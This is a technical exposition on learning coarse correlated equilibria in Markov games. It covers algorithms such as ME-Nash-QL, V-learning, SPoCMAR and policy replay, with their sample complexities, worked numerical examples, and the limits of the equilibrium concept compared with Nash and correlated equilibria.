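Nash-VI counts how often each cell led to each next state, so its memory grows with $S^2ABH$. Nash Q-learning avoids that table but must store its past policies. ME-Nash-QL, introduced by Li, Jiao and colleagues (2024) in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, needs neither the transition counts nor the past policies. It stores only a fixed number of tables with $SABH$ entries. In the 100-state example, each table has 100,000 entries, compared with ten million for Nash-VI's transition counts.

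ME-Nash-QL adds a reference value for each state to the Nash Q-learning update. This value is a rough estimate that the algorithm freezes once the upper and lower bounds differ by at most 1. Because the reference value is then fixed, the algorithm can average it over all past visits and use recent visits only to estimate the small remaining difference. Both estimates have low variance, which removes the extra factors of $H$. The CCE step is unchanged, and the output is again a single marginal policy for each player, taken from the episode with the smallest gap.

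Li, Jiao and colleagues report a sample complexity of $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ for ME-Nash-QL, counted in individual moves. In episodes this is $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$, the same as Nash-VI. ME-Nash-QL also has a second term, $H^6SAB/\varepsilon$ in episodes, which is smaller than Nash-VI's only when $S$ exceeds $H^3$. The paper gives Go as an example of a game with that many states, counting $2^{361}$, but no algorithm that keeps a table entry for every state could store them. A game with 10 steps and several thousand states is a more realistic case for ME-Nash-QL.

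### Multiplicative weights as the inner solver

Nash Q-learning, Nash-VI and ME-Nash-QL all compute the CCE by linear programming. The program needs no objective, because the proof works for any CCE. Xie and colleagues mention that the players could instead run a no-regret algorithm against each other, and MWU is the obvious choice. The maximiser's payoffs come from $\overline{Q}$ and the minimiser's from $H - \underline{Q}$, and the average joint play is the approximate CCE.

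An approximate CCE weakens only one line of the proof. If no player can gain more than $\varepsilon'$ by deviating, the CCE inequality becomes

$$\overline{V}_h(s) \ge \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu_h}\, \overline{Q}_h(s,a',b) - \varepsilon'.$$

The error passes back one step at a time, so by the first step the upper bound may be too low by $H\varepsilon'$. The lower bound may be too high by the same amount, and therefore

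$$V^{\dagger,\nu}_1(s_1) - V^{\mu,\dagger}_1(s_1) \le \overline{V}_1(s_1) - \underline{V}_1(s_1) + 2H\varepsilon'.$$

The argument that the gap shrinks is unaffected, because it only needs both bounds to average over the same joint distribution.

Choosing $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/(4H)$ spends half of the error on the solver and leaves the other half for sampling. Payoffs in the stage games range up to $H$, so the MWU round count for payoffs between 0 and 1 grows by a factor of $H^2$:

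$$T \ge \frac{H^2 \ln A}{2\varepsilon'^2} = \frac{8H^4 \ln A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $A$ is the larger of the two numbers of actions. With $H = 10$, $A = 10$ and ε = 1, which is 10% of the most a player can earn in an episode, this is about 184,000 rounds for every stage game.

If ε is always 10% of the maximum total reward, the number of rounds is $800H^2\ln A$, which grows with the square of the horizon. With 10 actions, it is about 7,400 for two steps and 4.6 million for fifty. At step $h$ at most $H-h+1$ rewards remain, so the algorithm can clip the table values at $H-h+1$ instead of $H$. For ten steps, this reduces the total number of rounds by about 60%. MWU can also stop early, since the program can check at any time how much a player would gain by deviating from the average play so far.

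For small stage games, the linear program still takes far less computation. With two players and ten actions each, MWU needs 200 multiplications per round, or 37 million over the full number of rounds. A textbook simplex method, which moves from one candidate solution to a better one, works on a table of about 20 rows and 120 columns. A program of this size typically takes about 60 moves, or around 150,000 multiplications, and the answer is exact apart from rounding. The difference matters more in Nash-VI. With 100 states and 10 steps, it solves a thousand stage games before every episode, while Nash Q-learning solves only ten per episode.

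By the same rough count, the simplex method needs about $12n^4$ multiplications for $n$ actions per player, while MWU with $H = 10$ and ε = 1 needs about $160{,}000\,n^2 \ln n$. The two counts are equal at around 270 actions. That point would be much higher with a linear programming code that exploits the regular pattern of the inequalities, a longer horizon, or a smaller ε.

Sampling actions reduces the work MWU needs in large games. With 1,000 actions per player, plain MWU needs about 1.1 trillion multiplications per stage game. The sampled version needs about 4.2 million rounds to keep the risk of failure below one in a billion. Each round takes 2,000 lookups, for a total of 8.4 billion. The simplex table for the same game would have two billion entries. With ten actions, sampling saves nothing, because the extra rounds add more work than the shorter rounds save.

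## General-sum Markov games with many players (from 2021)

In a two-player zero-sum game, the CCE is only a step towards a Nash equilibrium, and the players can discard the correlation once learning ends. With more players or unrestricted payoffs they can't, because the marginal policies of a CCE may be far from any Nash equilibrium. From 2021, researchers therefore made the CCE itself the goal. Their algorithms output a correlated joint policy from which no player can gain more than ε by opting out before the episode starts.

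### Working backwards through a known game

Players who know the rewards and transition probabilities can find a CCE by backward induction, a method that Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) treat as folklore in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*. Suppose there are $m$ players, and let $A$ be the largest number of actions that any of them has. Set $V_{i,H+1} = 0$ for every player $i$. Then, for $h = H, \dots, 1$ and every state $s$:

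1. Fill in the stage game's payoff tables, $Q_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \mathbb{E}_{s'} V_{i,h+1}(s')$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action.
2. Let all players run MWU on this game for $T$ rounds and store their strategies from every round.
3. Define the joint policy $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$ as follows: pick one of the $T$ rounds at random and have everyone play their strategy from that round.
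4. Set $V_{i,h}(s)$ to player $i$'s average expected payoff over the $T$ rounds.

Errors of δ per stage game add up to at most $H\delta$, so each stage game needs accuracy $\varepsilon/H$. Payoffs range up to $H$, so MWU needs $T = H^4 \ln A/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. With 10 steps, 10 actions per player and ε = 1 (10% of the most a player can earn), MWU needs 11,513 rounds per stage game, regardless of the number of players. A game with 100 states has 1,000 stage games, so it needs about 11.5 million rounds in total. With many players, the work per round becomes the bottleneck, and sampling actions reduces it just as in a normal-form game.

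A player who opts out can remember everything that has happened in the episode and act on it, but this doesn't help. Suppose that, from step $h+1$ on, no history allows the deviating player to expect more than $V_{i,h+1}(s') + (H-h)\delta$. At step $h$ the other players draw their actions afresh from $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$, so the past reveals nothing about what they will do next. Any action $a'$ is then worth at most

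$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\, Q_{i,h}(s, a', \mathbf{a}_{-i}) + (H-h)\delta \;\le\; V_{i,h}(s) + (H-h+1)\delta,$$

where the inequality is the approximate CCE condition of the stage game. At the first step the gain is therefore at most $H\delta$. Daskalakis and colleagues give the general reason. A player facing opponents with Markov policies has a single-agent problem, and such a problem always has an optimal policy that ignores history.

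Without the fresh draw, the policy may not be a CCE. Suppose the players meet in Shapley's game twice in a row, and the mediator draws one of the six cells and recommends it both times. A row player who follows earns an average of 1/2 per step, or 1 in total. A row player who opts out can play row 1 in the first step, which wins a third of the time, see which column the opponent uses, then match it in the second step and win for certain. The expected total is 4/3, so the policy isn't a CCE. If the mediator draws a new cell for the second step, opting out gives only 2/3.

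The guarantee holds for whichever CCE the solver finds, but the choice affects every earlier stage game. Suppose the sure payoff for staying in the gate and arena example is raised to 0.45. If MWU starts with equal weights in the arena, it stays at the Nash equilibrium there, and both players stay at the gate. If it starts with unequal weights and a very large step size, it behaves like fictitious play, and the column player's average share of the total payoff of 1 swings between about 0.41 and 0.59. If the program stops when that share is 0.41, the column player prefers to stay at the gate. If it stops when the share is 0.5, going together is an equilibrium and gives both players more than staying. All these records are approximate CCEs of the arena, and the number of rounds alone can decide which policy the players follow.

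Mao and Başar (2021) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* that general-sum games, unlike zero-sum games, have no common equilibrium value against which to measure a policy. The guarantees in this field therefore limit what a player can gain by deviating, not how much the players earn.

### Learning with joint tables

If nobody knows the game in advance, the players need to explore it. The paper that introduced Nash-VI also gives a version for any number of players, Multi-Nash-VI. It estimates the transition probabilities and keeps an upper and a lower bound on every player's action values. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step and gives each player's table of upper bounds to an equilibrium solver, which may return a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE.

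The proof for the CCE follows the zero-sum one but uses the lower bound differently. Player $i$'s upper bound at a state is an average over the joint policy $\pi$, and the CCE inequality makes it at least as large as what player $i$ could earn by deviating. The lower bound is an average over the same policy and is at most what player $i$ earns by following it. The gap between the two bounds is therefore at least player $i$'s gain from deviating, and the argument does not require the payoffs to sum to zero. The algorithm outputs the joint policy from the episode with the smallest maximum gap across players.

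Liu and colleagues proved that this takes about

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 \prod_{i=1}^m A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $A_i$ is player $i$'s number of actions. The bound is the same for all three solvers, so a CCE saves computing time here but no episodes. With a CE or CCE solver the algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the tables, while the Nash version has no such guarantee.

The product in the formula is the main obstacle. With 10 players who have 10 actions each, there are 10 billion joint actions at every state, and the algorithm learns about each separately. With 10 steps, 100 states and ε = 1, the formula gives $10^{18}$ episodes, which would take over 30,000 years at a million episodes per second. Researchers call this exponential growth with the number of players the curse of multiagents.

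Liu and colleagues also adapted VI-Zero, which explores without rewards, to many players. It needs about as many episodes as Multi-Nash-VI, but it outputs an estimated game in which every CCE is an approximate CCE of the true game. A designer can therefore choose among equilibria after learning, for instance by maximising the players' total payoff, whereas Multi-Nash-VI outputs only the equilibria that its solver returned.

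### V-learning

A player can learn to play well without a value for every joint action, because it only needs to know how its own actions perform against whatever the others are doing. V-learning relies on this. Each player keeps one value per state and step, together with one strategy over its own actions, and treats the others as part of a changing environment. Bai, Jin and Yu introduced the method in 2020 for zero-sum games. In 2021 three groups independently extended it to general-sum games with many players: Mao and Başar; Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*; and Song, Mei and Bai (2022, first appeared in 2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*.

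Every player runs the following algorithm independently:

1. Start with $V_h(s) = H+1-h$, the highest possible value, and a uniform strategy $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$ at every state and step.
2. In state $s$ at step $h$, draw an action $a$ from $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$, then observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Let $t$ count the visits to $s$ at this step so far.
3. Set $\tilde V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde V_h(s) + \alpha_t\,[\,r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\,]$ with $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$, and let $V_h(s)$ be the smaller of $\tilde V_h(s)$ and $H+1-h$.
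4. Report the loss $\ell_t = (H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ for action $a$ to a bandit algorithm that belongs to this state and step, and use the strategy it returns on the next visit.

A bandit algorithm is a learning rule for players who see only the result of the action they took. Ordinary MWU needs the payoff of every action, so the bandit version estimates the missing ones:

$$\hat\ell_t(a) = \frac{\ell_t}{\pi_t(a) + \gamma} \ \text{ for the action taken,} \qquad \hat\ell_t(a) = 0 \ \text{ for all others.}$$

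If $\gamma$ is zero, an action with probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.4 has an estimated loss of 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.4. A small positive $\gamma$ prevents rare actions from producing very large estimates. The estimated losses vary much more than the true losses, so the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of actions rather than the square root of its logarithm.

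The bound holds for any sequence of losses, so it still applies when the other players change their strategies. Players don't need to see each other's actions, communicate during learning, or know how many other players there are.

### Why recent visits count more

After $t$ visits, the value in step 3 is a weighted average of what the player observed on each of them. Visit $j$ has weight

$$\alpha_t^j = \alpha_j \prod_{l=j+1}^{t} (1-\alpha_l).$$

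If the horizon is 10 steps and the players have visited a state 100 times, the latest ten visits carry about two thirds of the weight, and the first fifty together carry less than 0.1%.

With an equal-weight average, $\alpha_t = 1/t$, an error in the estimate of $V_{h+1}$ on visit $j$ would enter every later average with weight $1/t$, and these weights add up to about $\ln(N/j)$ by visit $N$. Passing an error back one step could thus multiply it by a logarithmic factor, and passing it back $H$ steps could multiply it by that factor to the power $H$. With the step size $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$, the weights on visit $j$ over all later averages add up to exactly $1 + 1/H$, so over $H$ steps errors grow by at most a factor of $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than 2.72.

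The bandit algorithm must use the same weights. An ordinary regret bound compares the player's equally weighted average payoff with that of the best fixed action, but the value estimate here is a weighted average. A player could have low ordinary regret and still have done badly on the recent visits that dominate it. Jin and colleagues therefore require a bound on weighted regret, which bandit MWU satisfies if its exponents use the same weights:

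$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda_t \sum_{j=1}^t \alpha_t^j\, \hat\ell_j(a)\Big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ controls how strongly the player reacts. Only about $t/H$ recent visits count, so the regret is larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$. In units of payoff it is about $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$, ignoring logarithms, and the bonus $\beta_t$ has the same size.

The bonus makes $V_h(s)$ an upper bound on what a deviating player could earn. Let $k_j$ be the episode of the $j$-th visit, and let $V_{h+1}^{k_j}$ be the player's value estimate in that episode. Suppose the claim holds at step $h+1$, and that the others replay their strategies from visit $j$ with probability $\alpha_t^j$. Then a deviating player earns at most

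$$\max_{a'} \sum_{j=1}^t \alpha_t^j\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a',\mathbf{a}_{-i}) + V_{h+1}^{k_j}(s') \,\right], \qquad \mathbf{a}_{-i} \text{ drawn from the strategies in episode } k_j.$$

By the weighted regret bound, this is at most the weighted average of the payoffs the player received, plus the regret and some sampling noise. The bonuses cover both the regret and the noise, so the total is at most $V_h(s)$.

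Adding up the bonuses gives the number of episodes. At one step, $K$ episodes spread over $S$ states contribute at most about $2\sqrt{H^3A \cdot SK}$. Over $H$ steps this makes $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$, apart from constants, so the average gain from deviating falls to ε after about

$$K = \frac{H^5 S \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Jin and colleagues and Song and colleagues both proved this bound. Mao and Başar's bound has another factor of $H$. For the ten-player example, $H^5S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ is $10^8$ episodes, compared with $10^{18}$ for Multi-Nash-VI. The number of players affects it only through a logarithm.

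Any algorithm needs at least about $H^3S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so V-learning may need $H^2$ times as many as the best possible algorithm. Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of $H$ to the step size and expect that a sharper regret bound could remove the other. Finding a CE takes more episodes, about $H^5S\max_i A_i^2/\varepsilon^2$, because the bandit algorithm must also compete with players who swap one action for another.

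### A saving in samples as well as computing time

With many players, aiming for a CCE also reduces how much the players must observe. Song and colleagues contrast their result with the lower bound for approximate Nash equilibria, which can require a number of payoff lookups exponential in the number of players, even in one-step games where each player has only two actions. A faster computer wouldn't reduce the number of lookups. V-learning finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, but the number of episodes it needs barely depends on the number of players.

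The lower bound concerns games without special structure. Song and colleagues also studied Markov potential games, where a single function of the joint policy changes by the amount any player gains from deviating alone. Each time one player improves their policy, they increase this function, which is bounded. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games takes a number of episodes proportional to the sum of the players' action counts, not their product, though the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$.

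### Replaying the past with a shared random index

V-learning's guarantee applies to a mixture of its past strategies, not to any single one. To play this mixture, the players must choose the same past visit at the same time, so they need to share a random seed beforehand. The procedure that Jin and colleagues describe is much like the certified policy of Nash Q-learning, except that the players share the random draws. They first use the seed to draw an episode number, the index. At each state, they use it to pick one of the $t$ visits to that state before the indexed episode, choosing visit $j$ with probability $\alpha_t^j$. Each player then draws an action from their own strategy in the episode of that visit, and that episode's number becomes the new index.

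Suppose the seed gives episode 700. Every episode starts in the same state, so the players have 699 earlier visits to choose from and may draw number 640. They play their first-step strategies from episode 640 and arrive in some state $s$. Before episode 640 they had been in $s$ at the second step 58 times. If they draw the 55th of these visits, from episode 602, they play the strategies they had then. Each draw gives an earlier episode than the one before.

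This policy isn't Markov, since the same state can lead to different strategies depending on the index. Learning the index doesn't let a deviating player exceed the proof's bound on their earnings, whereas in the repeated Shapley game the player could profit by learning the mediator's draw from the opponent's first action. The bound uses a separate best continuation for each past visit, as if the player learned after every step which visit the others had just replayed. Knowing the old index doesn't help predict which visit the seed will select next beyond what the proof already allows.

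A joint policy for ten players with ten actions each normally needs a probability for each of the 10 billion joint actions at every state and step, or $10^{13}$ numbers for 100 states and 10 steps. V-learning instead stores a record of each player's past strategies. Each episode changes only the strategies at the ten states it visits, with 100 probabilities per state, so the record of $10^8$ episodes contains $10^{11}$ numbers. With 20 players, the joint table would grow to $10^{23}$ numbers, while the record would only double for the same number of episodes. For two or three players, the joint table is much smaller than the record, so V-learning's output is an inconvenient way to store a policy.

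In zero-sum games, the players can follow the procedure with separate seeds, and Jin and colleagues also showed how to replace it with a simple Markov policy. They never let a value estimate rise. This is valid in zero-sum games because every estimate is an upper bound on the value that all equilibria share, but equilibria in general-sum games can have different values.

V-learning keeps regret low separately at each state. This is weaker than low regret in the whole Markov game, which requires a player to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy against arbitrary opponents. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that regret there can be exponential in the horizon. The theorem that turns low regret into a CCE in normal-form games therefore has no direct counterpart in Markov games, and V-learning works because all players use the same kind of algorithm.

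Less is known about play that never restarts. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies what independent learners achieve in such games if their policies never settle. It is an open question whether they can keep regret low in general with only partial feedback. The paper proposes a weaker equilibrium, the Markov Bayes CCE, which describes the whole sequence of policies the learners pass through and doesn't require convergence to a single policy.

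### Markov policies without a joint table

Backward induction produces a Markov policy because it finishes step $h+1$ before starting step $h$. A learner can do the same if it can sample any state on demand. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) assumes such a simulator. Its algorithm works backwards and runs MWU for $K$ rounds at each state and step. In each round, each player tries each of their actions once while the others sample from their current strategies, so a round takes $\sum_i A_i$ samples per state. The output at each state is a mixture of product policies, and the players draw a new product policy from the mixture at every step.

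A simple analysis would require about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rounds at each step, because payoffs range up to $H$ and errors add up over $H$ steps. Li, Chi and colleagues need only about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their bonuses depend on how much the sampled payoffs actually vary, and the variances over an episode add up to less than the worst case at every step would suggest. The total is

$$\frac{H^4 S \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

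samples, where each sample is a single move, not an episode. The lower bound has $\max_i A_i$ in place of the sum, so the algorithm is within a factor of $m$ of the best possible, ignoring logarithms. The bound also holds for every ε, with no second term that dominates until ε is small.

Without a simulator, the players must first reach a state before they can learn about it. The SPoCMAR algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues keeps a collection of policies that together reach as many states as possible. Each stage works backwards from the last step. For step $h$, the players follow each policy in the collection for $h-1$ steps and then let new bandit algorithms choose their actions. The frequencies of the joint actions they take become the policy for step $h$. States that the collection can't yet reach get the highest possible value, which encourages the players to find them. If the finished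 policy reaches a new state often enough, it joins the collection and another stage begins. Otherwise the algorithm stops and outputs that policy. Each extra stage adds at least one combination of state and step to those the collection reaches, so there are at most $HS + 1$ stages.

SPoCMAR was the first algorithm to learn a Markov CCE without needing exponentially many episodes in the number of players. But it still takes about $H^{10}S^3\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. The extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ comes from states that are hard to reach. The algorithm can ignore a state only if the probability of reaching it is small compared with ε, so it must visit some states about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times even though each visit takes about $1/\varepsilon$ episodes.

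Two papers from February 2023, one by Wang and colleagues and the other *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* by Cui, Zhang and Du, reduced this to $H^6S^2\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$. Both use a technique that the second paper calls policy replay. The players keep every policy they have learned. To update their strategies at step $h$, they follow a random past policy to reach that step and then collect new data, because data from earlier iterations reflects strategies that the other players no longer use. A state that past policies rarely visit gets a large bonus. Either the new policy also rarely visits that state, so the error there hardly matters, or the new policy visits it often and joins the mixture that later iterations use.

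The table shows the number of episodes each bound gives for 10 steps, 100 states, 10 players with 10 actions each, and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Episodes | In the example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Nash-VI, Liu and colleagues | $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{18}$ | Markov |
| V-learning, Jin and colleagues and Song and colleagues | $H^5S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ | history-dependent |
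| V-learning, Mao and Başar | $H^6S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ | history-dependent |
| SPoCMAR, Daskalakis and colleagues | $H^{10}S^3\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^3$ | $10^{17}$ | Markov |
| Policy replay, Cui and colleagues and Wang and colleagues | $H^6S^2\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{11}$ | Markov |
| Lower bound | $H^3S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^6$ | any |

For ten players, SPoCMAR's bound is hardly better than that of Multi-Nash-VI, but its advantage grows with the number of players. Adding an eleventh player multiplies the Multi-Nash-VI bound by ten and leaves SPoCMAR's almost unchanged. Policy replay still needs a thousand times as many episodes as V-learning in this example, though no lower bound shows that learning a Markov policy requires more episodes. All the Markov policies in the table may depend on the step as well as the state. A stationary CCE, which does not depend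 on the step, is hard to compute even in a known game.

### Too many states to list

All these counts grow with the number of states. The usual remedy is to describe states and actions by a limited number of features, as Xie et al. did for zero-sum games with features of the joint action. With many players, joint-action features bring back the curse of multiagents, because a game given as a table needs one feature for each joint action. Cui et al. and Wang et al. instead give each player separate features of the state and that player's own action. They assume that the player's value, averaged over the other players' actions, is linear in these features.

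V-learning can't use such features directly because it runs a separate bandit algorithm at every state, while features link the states together. Designing a bandit algorithm that handles both changing opponents and linked states was largely an open problem. Both papers avoid this problem because their players learn together, so the others can hold their strategies fixed while one player collects enough samples to estimate the payoff of every action. The players can then use ordinary full-information rules such as MWU.

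The main weakness is the assumption that a player's values stay linear whatever the other players do. Wang and colleagues point out that if this assumption had to hold for every policy of the other players, the game would essentially be a small tabular game. They therefore require it only for policies that choose the best action according to some linear function. Cui and colleagues require it for the policies that their algorithm can produce, which is harder to check in advance.

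The bounds are polynomial in the number of players, but still large. Cui and colleagues' algorithm needs about $m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ episodes for $d$ features per player. If we treat the ten-player example as a linear game with one feature per state and action, then $d = 1{,}000$ and the bound is $10^{26}$ episodes, far more than any tabular algorithm in the table needs. Wang and colleagues improve the dependence on accuracy to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but their bound grows with the number of actions. For more general function classes, they can guarantee only a CCE in which deviating players must choose from a fixed set of policies.

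*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses the same separate linear features for robust games, in which players prepare for the worst case among transition probabilities close to the estimated ones. For large state spaces, the number of samples it needs does not grow exponentially with the number of players, whether the samples come from a simulator or from actual play.

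### When players can see the total

Two algorithms from 2026 use a structure that many large games share. In an aggregative Markov game, a player's immediate reward depends on the player's own action and a summary of what the others do, such as total electricity demand. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) presents a form of V-learning that divides the visits to each state into stages. A player updates the value of a state only at the end of a stage, using an equally weighted average of that stage's results. Each stage is up to $1 + 1/H$ times as long as the last, so old data loses influence much as it does under the step size $(H+1)/(H+t)$, and ordinary regret bounds are enough. The algorithm lengthens the next stage when this summary of the others' actions has fluctuated a lot. It also replaces MWU with a bandit rule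 called Tsallis-INF, in which an action's probability falls with the square of its estimated loss instead of exponentially.

Their bound, $H^5S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$, is the same as for V-learning in general games, so the theory shows no gain from the structure. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) uses the total more directly. A player who knows their own reward function can compute from the total what every action would have earned immediately. The algorithm gives these exact losses to an exponential-weights rule, together with a forecast based on the average loss so far in the stage. It still has to estimate the value of the next state from the one action the player took, because where other actions would have led can't be worked out from the total.

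That remaining uncertainty keeps the worst-case bound at $H^5S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$. When the forecasts are good, the bound on a player's gain from deviating within a stage is tighter than for the standard bandit rule. In simulations of an electricity grid where users respond to prices, players had less to gain by deviating from the policies the algorithm learned than from those of earlier stage-based algorithms.

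## What a coarse correlated equilibrium gives up compared with a Nash equilibrium

In general-sum games the players play the CCE itself, so the weaknesses of the concept affect what they do and earn.

### Dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A Nash equilibrium never uses such an action, but Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showed in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) that a CCE can put all its probability on strictly dominated actions. Boone and Mertikopoulos illustrate this in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (2023) with the following payoffs for the row player. The game is symmetric, so the column player's payoffs follow by swapping the roles.

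| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

We can think of the actions as ways of travelling to one of two places, where the players want to meet. A and B go to the same place, and B costs 1/3 more than A. C and D go to the other place, and D costs more than C. No player should ever choose B or D.

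Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and sends both players to B or both to D. They always meet, and each gets 2/3. A player who opts out and commits to A pays the lower fare but meets the other player only half the time, for an average of 1/2. Committing to C also gives 1/2, while B and D give 1/6. Opting out therefore lowers a player's average payoff by at least 1/6, because the lost coordination is worth more than any saving on the fare. The distribution is a CCE even though both players always use strictly dominated actions, and it would remain one with any extra fare up to 1/2.

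Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's second example shows how much lower the players' payoffs can be in a CCE than in a Nash equilibrium. Both players receive the same payoff: 2 at (A, A), 1 if one plays A and the other B, 0 at (B, B), −4 if one plays A and the other C, −1 if one plays B and the other C, and −2 at (C, C). B always gives a higher payoff than C, and once C is removed, A always gives a higher payoff than B, so (A, A) is the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose the mediator picks A, B or C with equal probability and recommends it to both players. Each player averages 0 by following the recommendations, 0 by committing to B, and −1/3 by committing to A, so this is a CCE. Each player gets 2 less than in the Nash equilibrium.

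A correlated equilibrium (CE) rules this out. In the first game, a player who hears "B" gains 1/3 by playing A instead, so an exact CE never recommends B. If an ε-approximate CE recommends B with probability $p$, always replacing it with A gains $p/3$, so $p$ is at most 3ε, or 3% for ε = 0.01.

The price is a more complicated learning rule. For a CE, every player needs low swap regret, which measures how much more the player would have earned under the best fixed rule for replacing each action with another. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games*, note that the known rules for this all involve an extra computation in every round. The standard construction, by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, works as follows for a player with $A$ actions:

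1. Run $A$ copies of MWU. Copy $j$ produces a distribution $q_j$ over replacements for action $j$.
2. Find a mixed strategy $x$ with $x(a) = \sum_j x(j)\, q_j(a)$ for every action $a$. This is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain.
3. Play $x$, observe the payoffs $u$, and report the payoffs $x(j)\,u$ to copy $j$.

Because of step 2, playing $x$ is the same as drawing an action $j$ from $x$ and replacing it with an action drawn from copy $j$. The external regret of copy $j$ is therefore exactly what the player could have gained by replacing $j$ with another action, and the copies' regrets add up to the swap regret. Applying the MWU bound to each copy gives a total of at most $A\sqrt{T \ln A/2}$, so an ε-approximate CE takes up to $A^2 \ln A/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For 100 actions and ε = 0.01, that is 230 million rounds, compared with 23,026 for a CCE. A sharper analysis replaces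 $A^2$ by roughly $A$, because the payoffs of copy $j$ shrink with $x(j)$.

Players who want only to avoid dominated actions may not need any of this, because MWU already drops those actions. In the first game, A earns 1/3 more than B whatever the opponent does, so B's weight relative to A's shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\eta/3}$ each round. D's weight shrinks relative to C's at the same rate. Payoffs in that game span 4/3, so MWU with four actions and ε = 0.01 needs 12,323 rounds and a step size of 0.0225. If the players start with equal weights, B and D together receive an average probability of about 0.75% over those rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that the beliefs of a broad class of no-regret learners eventually put no weight on strictly dominated actions in two-player games, and they extend the result to exponential weights.

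Boone and Mertikopoulos go further and show that a group of actions is stable under such learning exactly when no player can leave it without losing something. The smallest such groups contain no dominated actions, including actions that become dominated only after others are removed. Exponential weights approach these smallest groups at a geometric rate if play starts close enough.

Other solvers don't provide this protection. A linear program without an objective may return any CCE, including the coin toss between B and D. If the program has the payoff table, it can delete dominated actions first. This is harder when players see only the payoffs of the actions they take. According to *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022), earlier methods in that setting needed a number of samples exponential in the number of players to avoid actions that repeated elimination would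 remove. The paper gives algorithms that find a CCE or CE without those actions using a polynomial number of samples.

### The shared signal and obedience

To play a CCE, the players must act on the same random draw. If the two travellers instead randomize independently using their marginals, each chooses B or D with equal probability. They meet only half the time and get an average payoff of 1/6, while a player who switched to A would get 1/2.

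The signal can be short. If the CCE comes from $T$ rounds of MWU, the players only have to agree on a random number between 1 and $T$, which takes 14 random bits when $T$ is 11,513. A shared seed can supply these bits, as in V-learning, but strangers have no such seed. Boone and Mertikopoulos stress that players who learn independently have no common correlating device, so a result about their average joint play may give little information about how they behave on any given day.

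Players may also have reason to disobey their recommendations, because the CCE conditions cover only players who decide before they hear anything. A traveller who hears "B" knows where the other is going and does better to take A. If both travellers disobey in this way, each gets 1 instead of 2/3. In Shapley's game, by contrast, if the column player disobeys the CCE that favours the row player, the row player's payoff falls from 2/3 to zero.

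A CCE is therefore suitable for players who can commit themselves, such as programs that run a fixed joint policy under a single owner. It's a poor prediction for people who hear a recommendation and then decide for themselves. They need a CE, or a CCE in which every recommendation is safe to announce. For example, suppose two players get 3 and 1 at one joint action, 1 and 3 at another, and nothing otherwise. If they randomise independently and symmetrically, each gets 3/4 in equilibrium. A public coin that picks one of the two good outcomes gives each of them 2 on average, and nobody wants to disobey, because both outcomes are Nash equilibria. (Obedience becomes more demanding still when the mediator recommends whole policies for a Markov game.)

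### Which equilibrium the players get

The travellers' game has several CCEs. At (A, A) each player gets 1, and the coin toss between B and D gives each 2/3. MWU with equal starting weights gives only 1/2. A and C earn the same in every round, so each player drifts towards choosing A or C with probability 1/2, independently of the other. With slightly more initial weight on A, both would have ended at (A, A).

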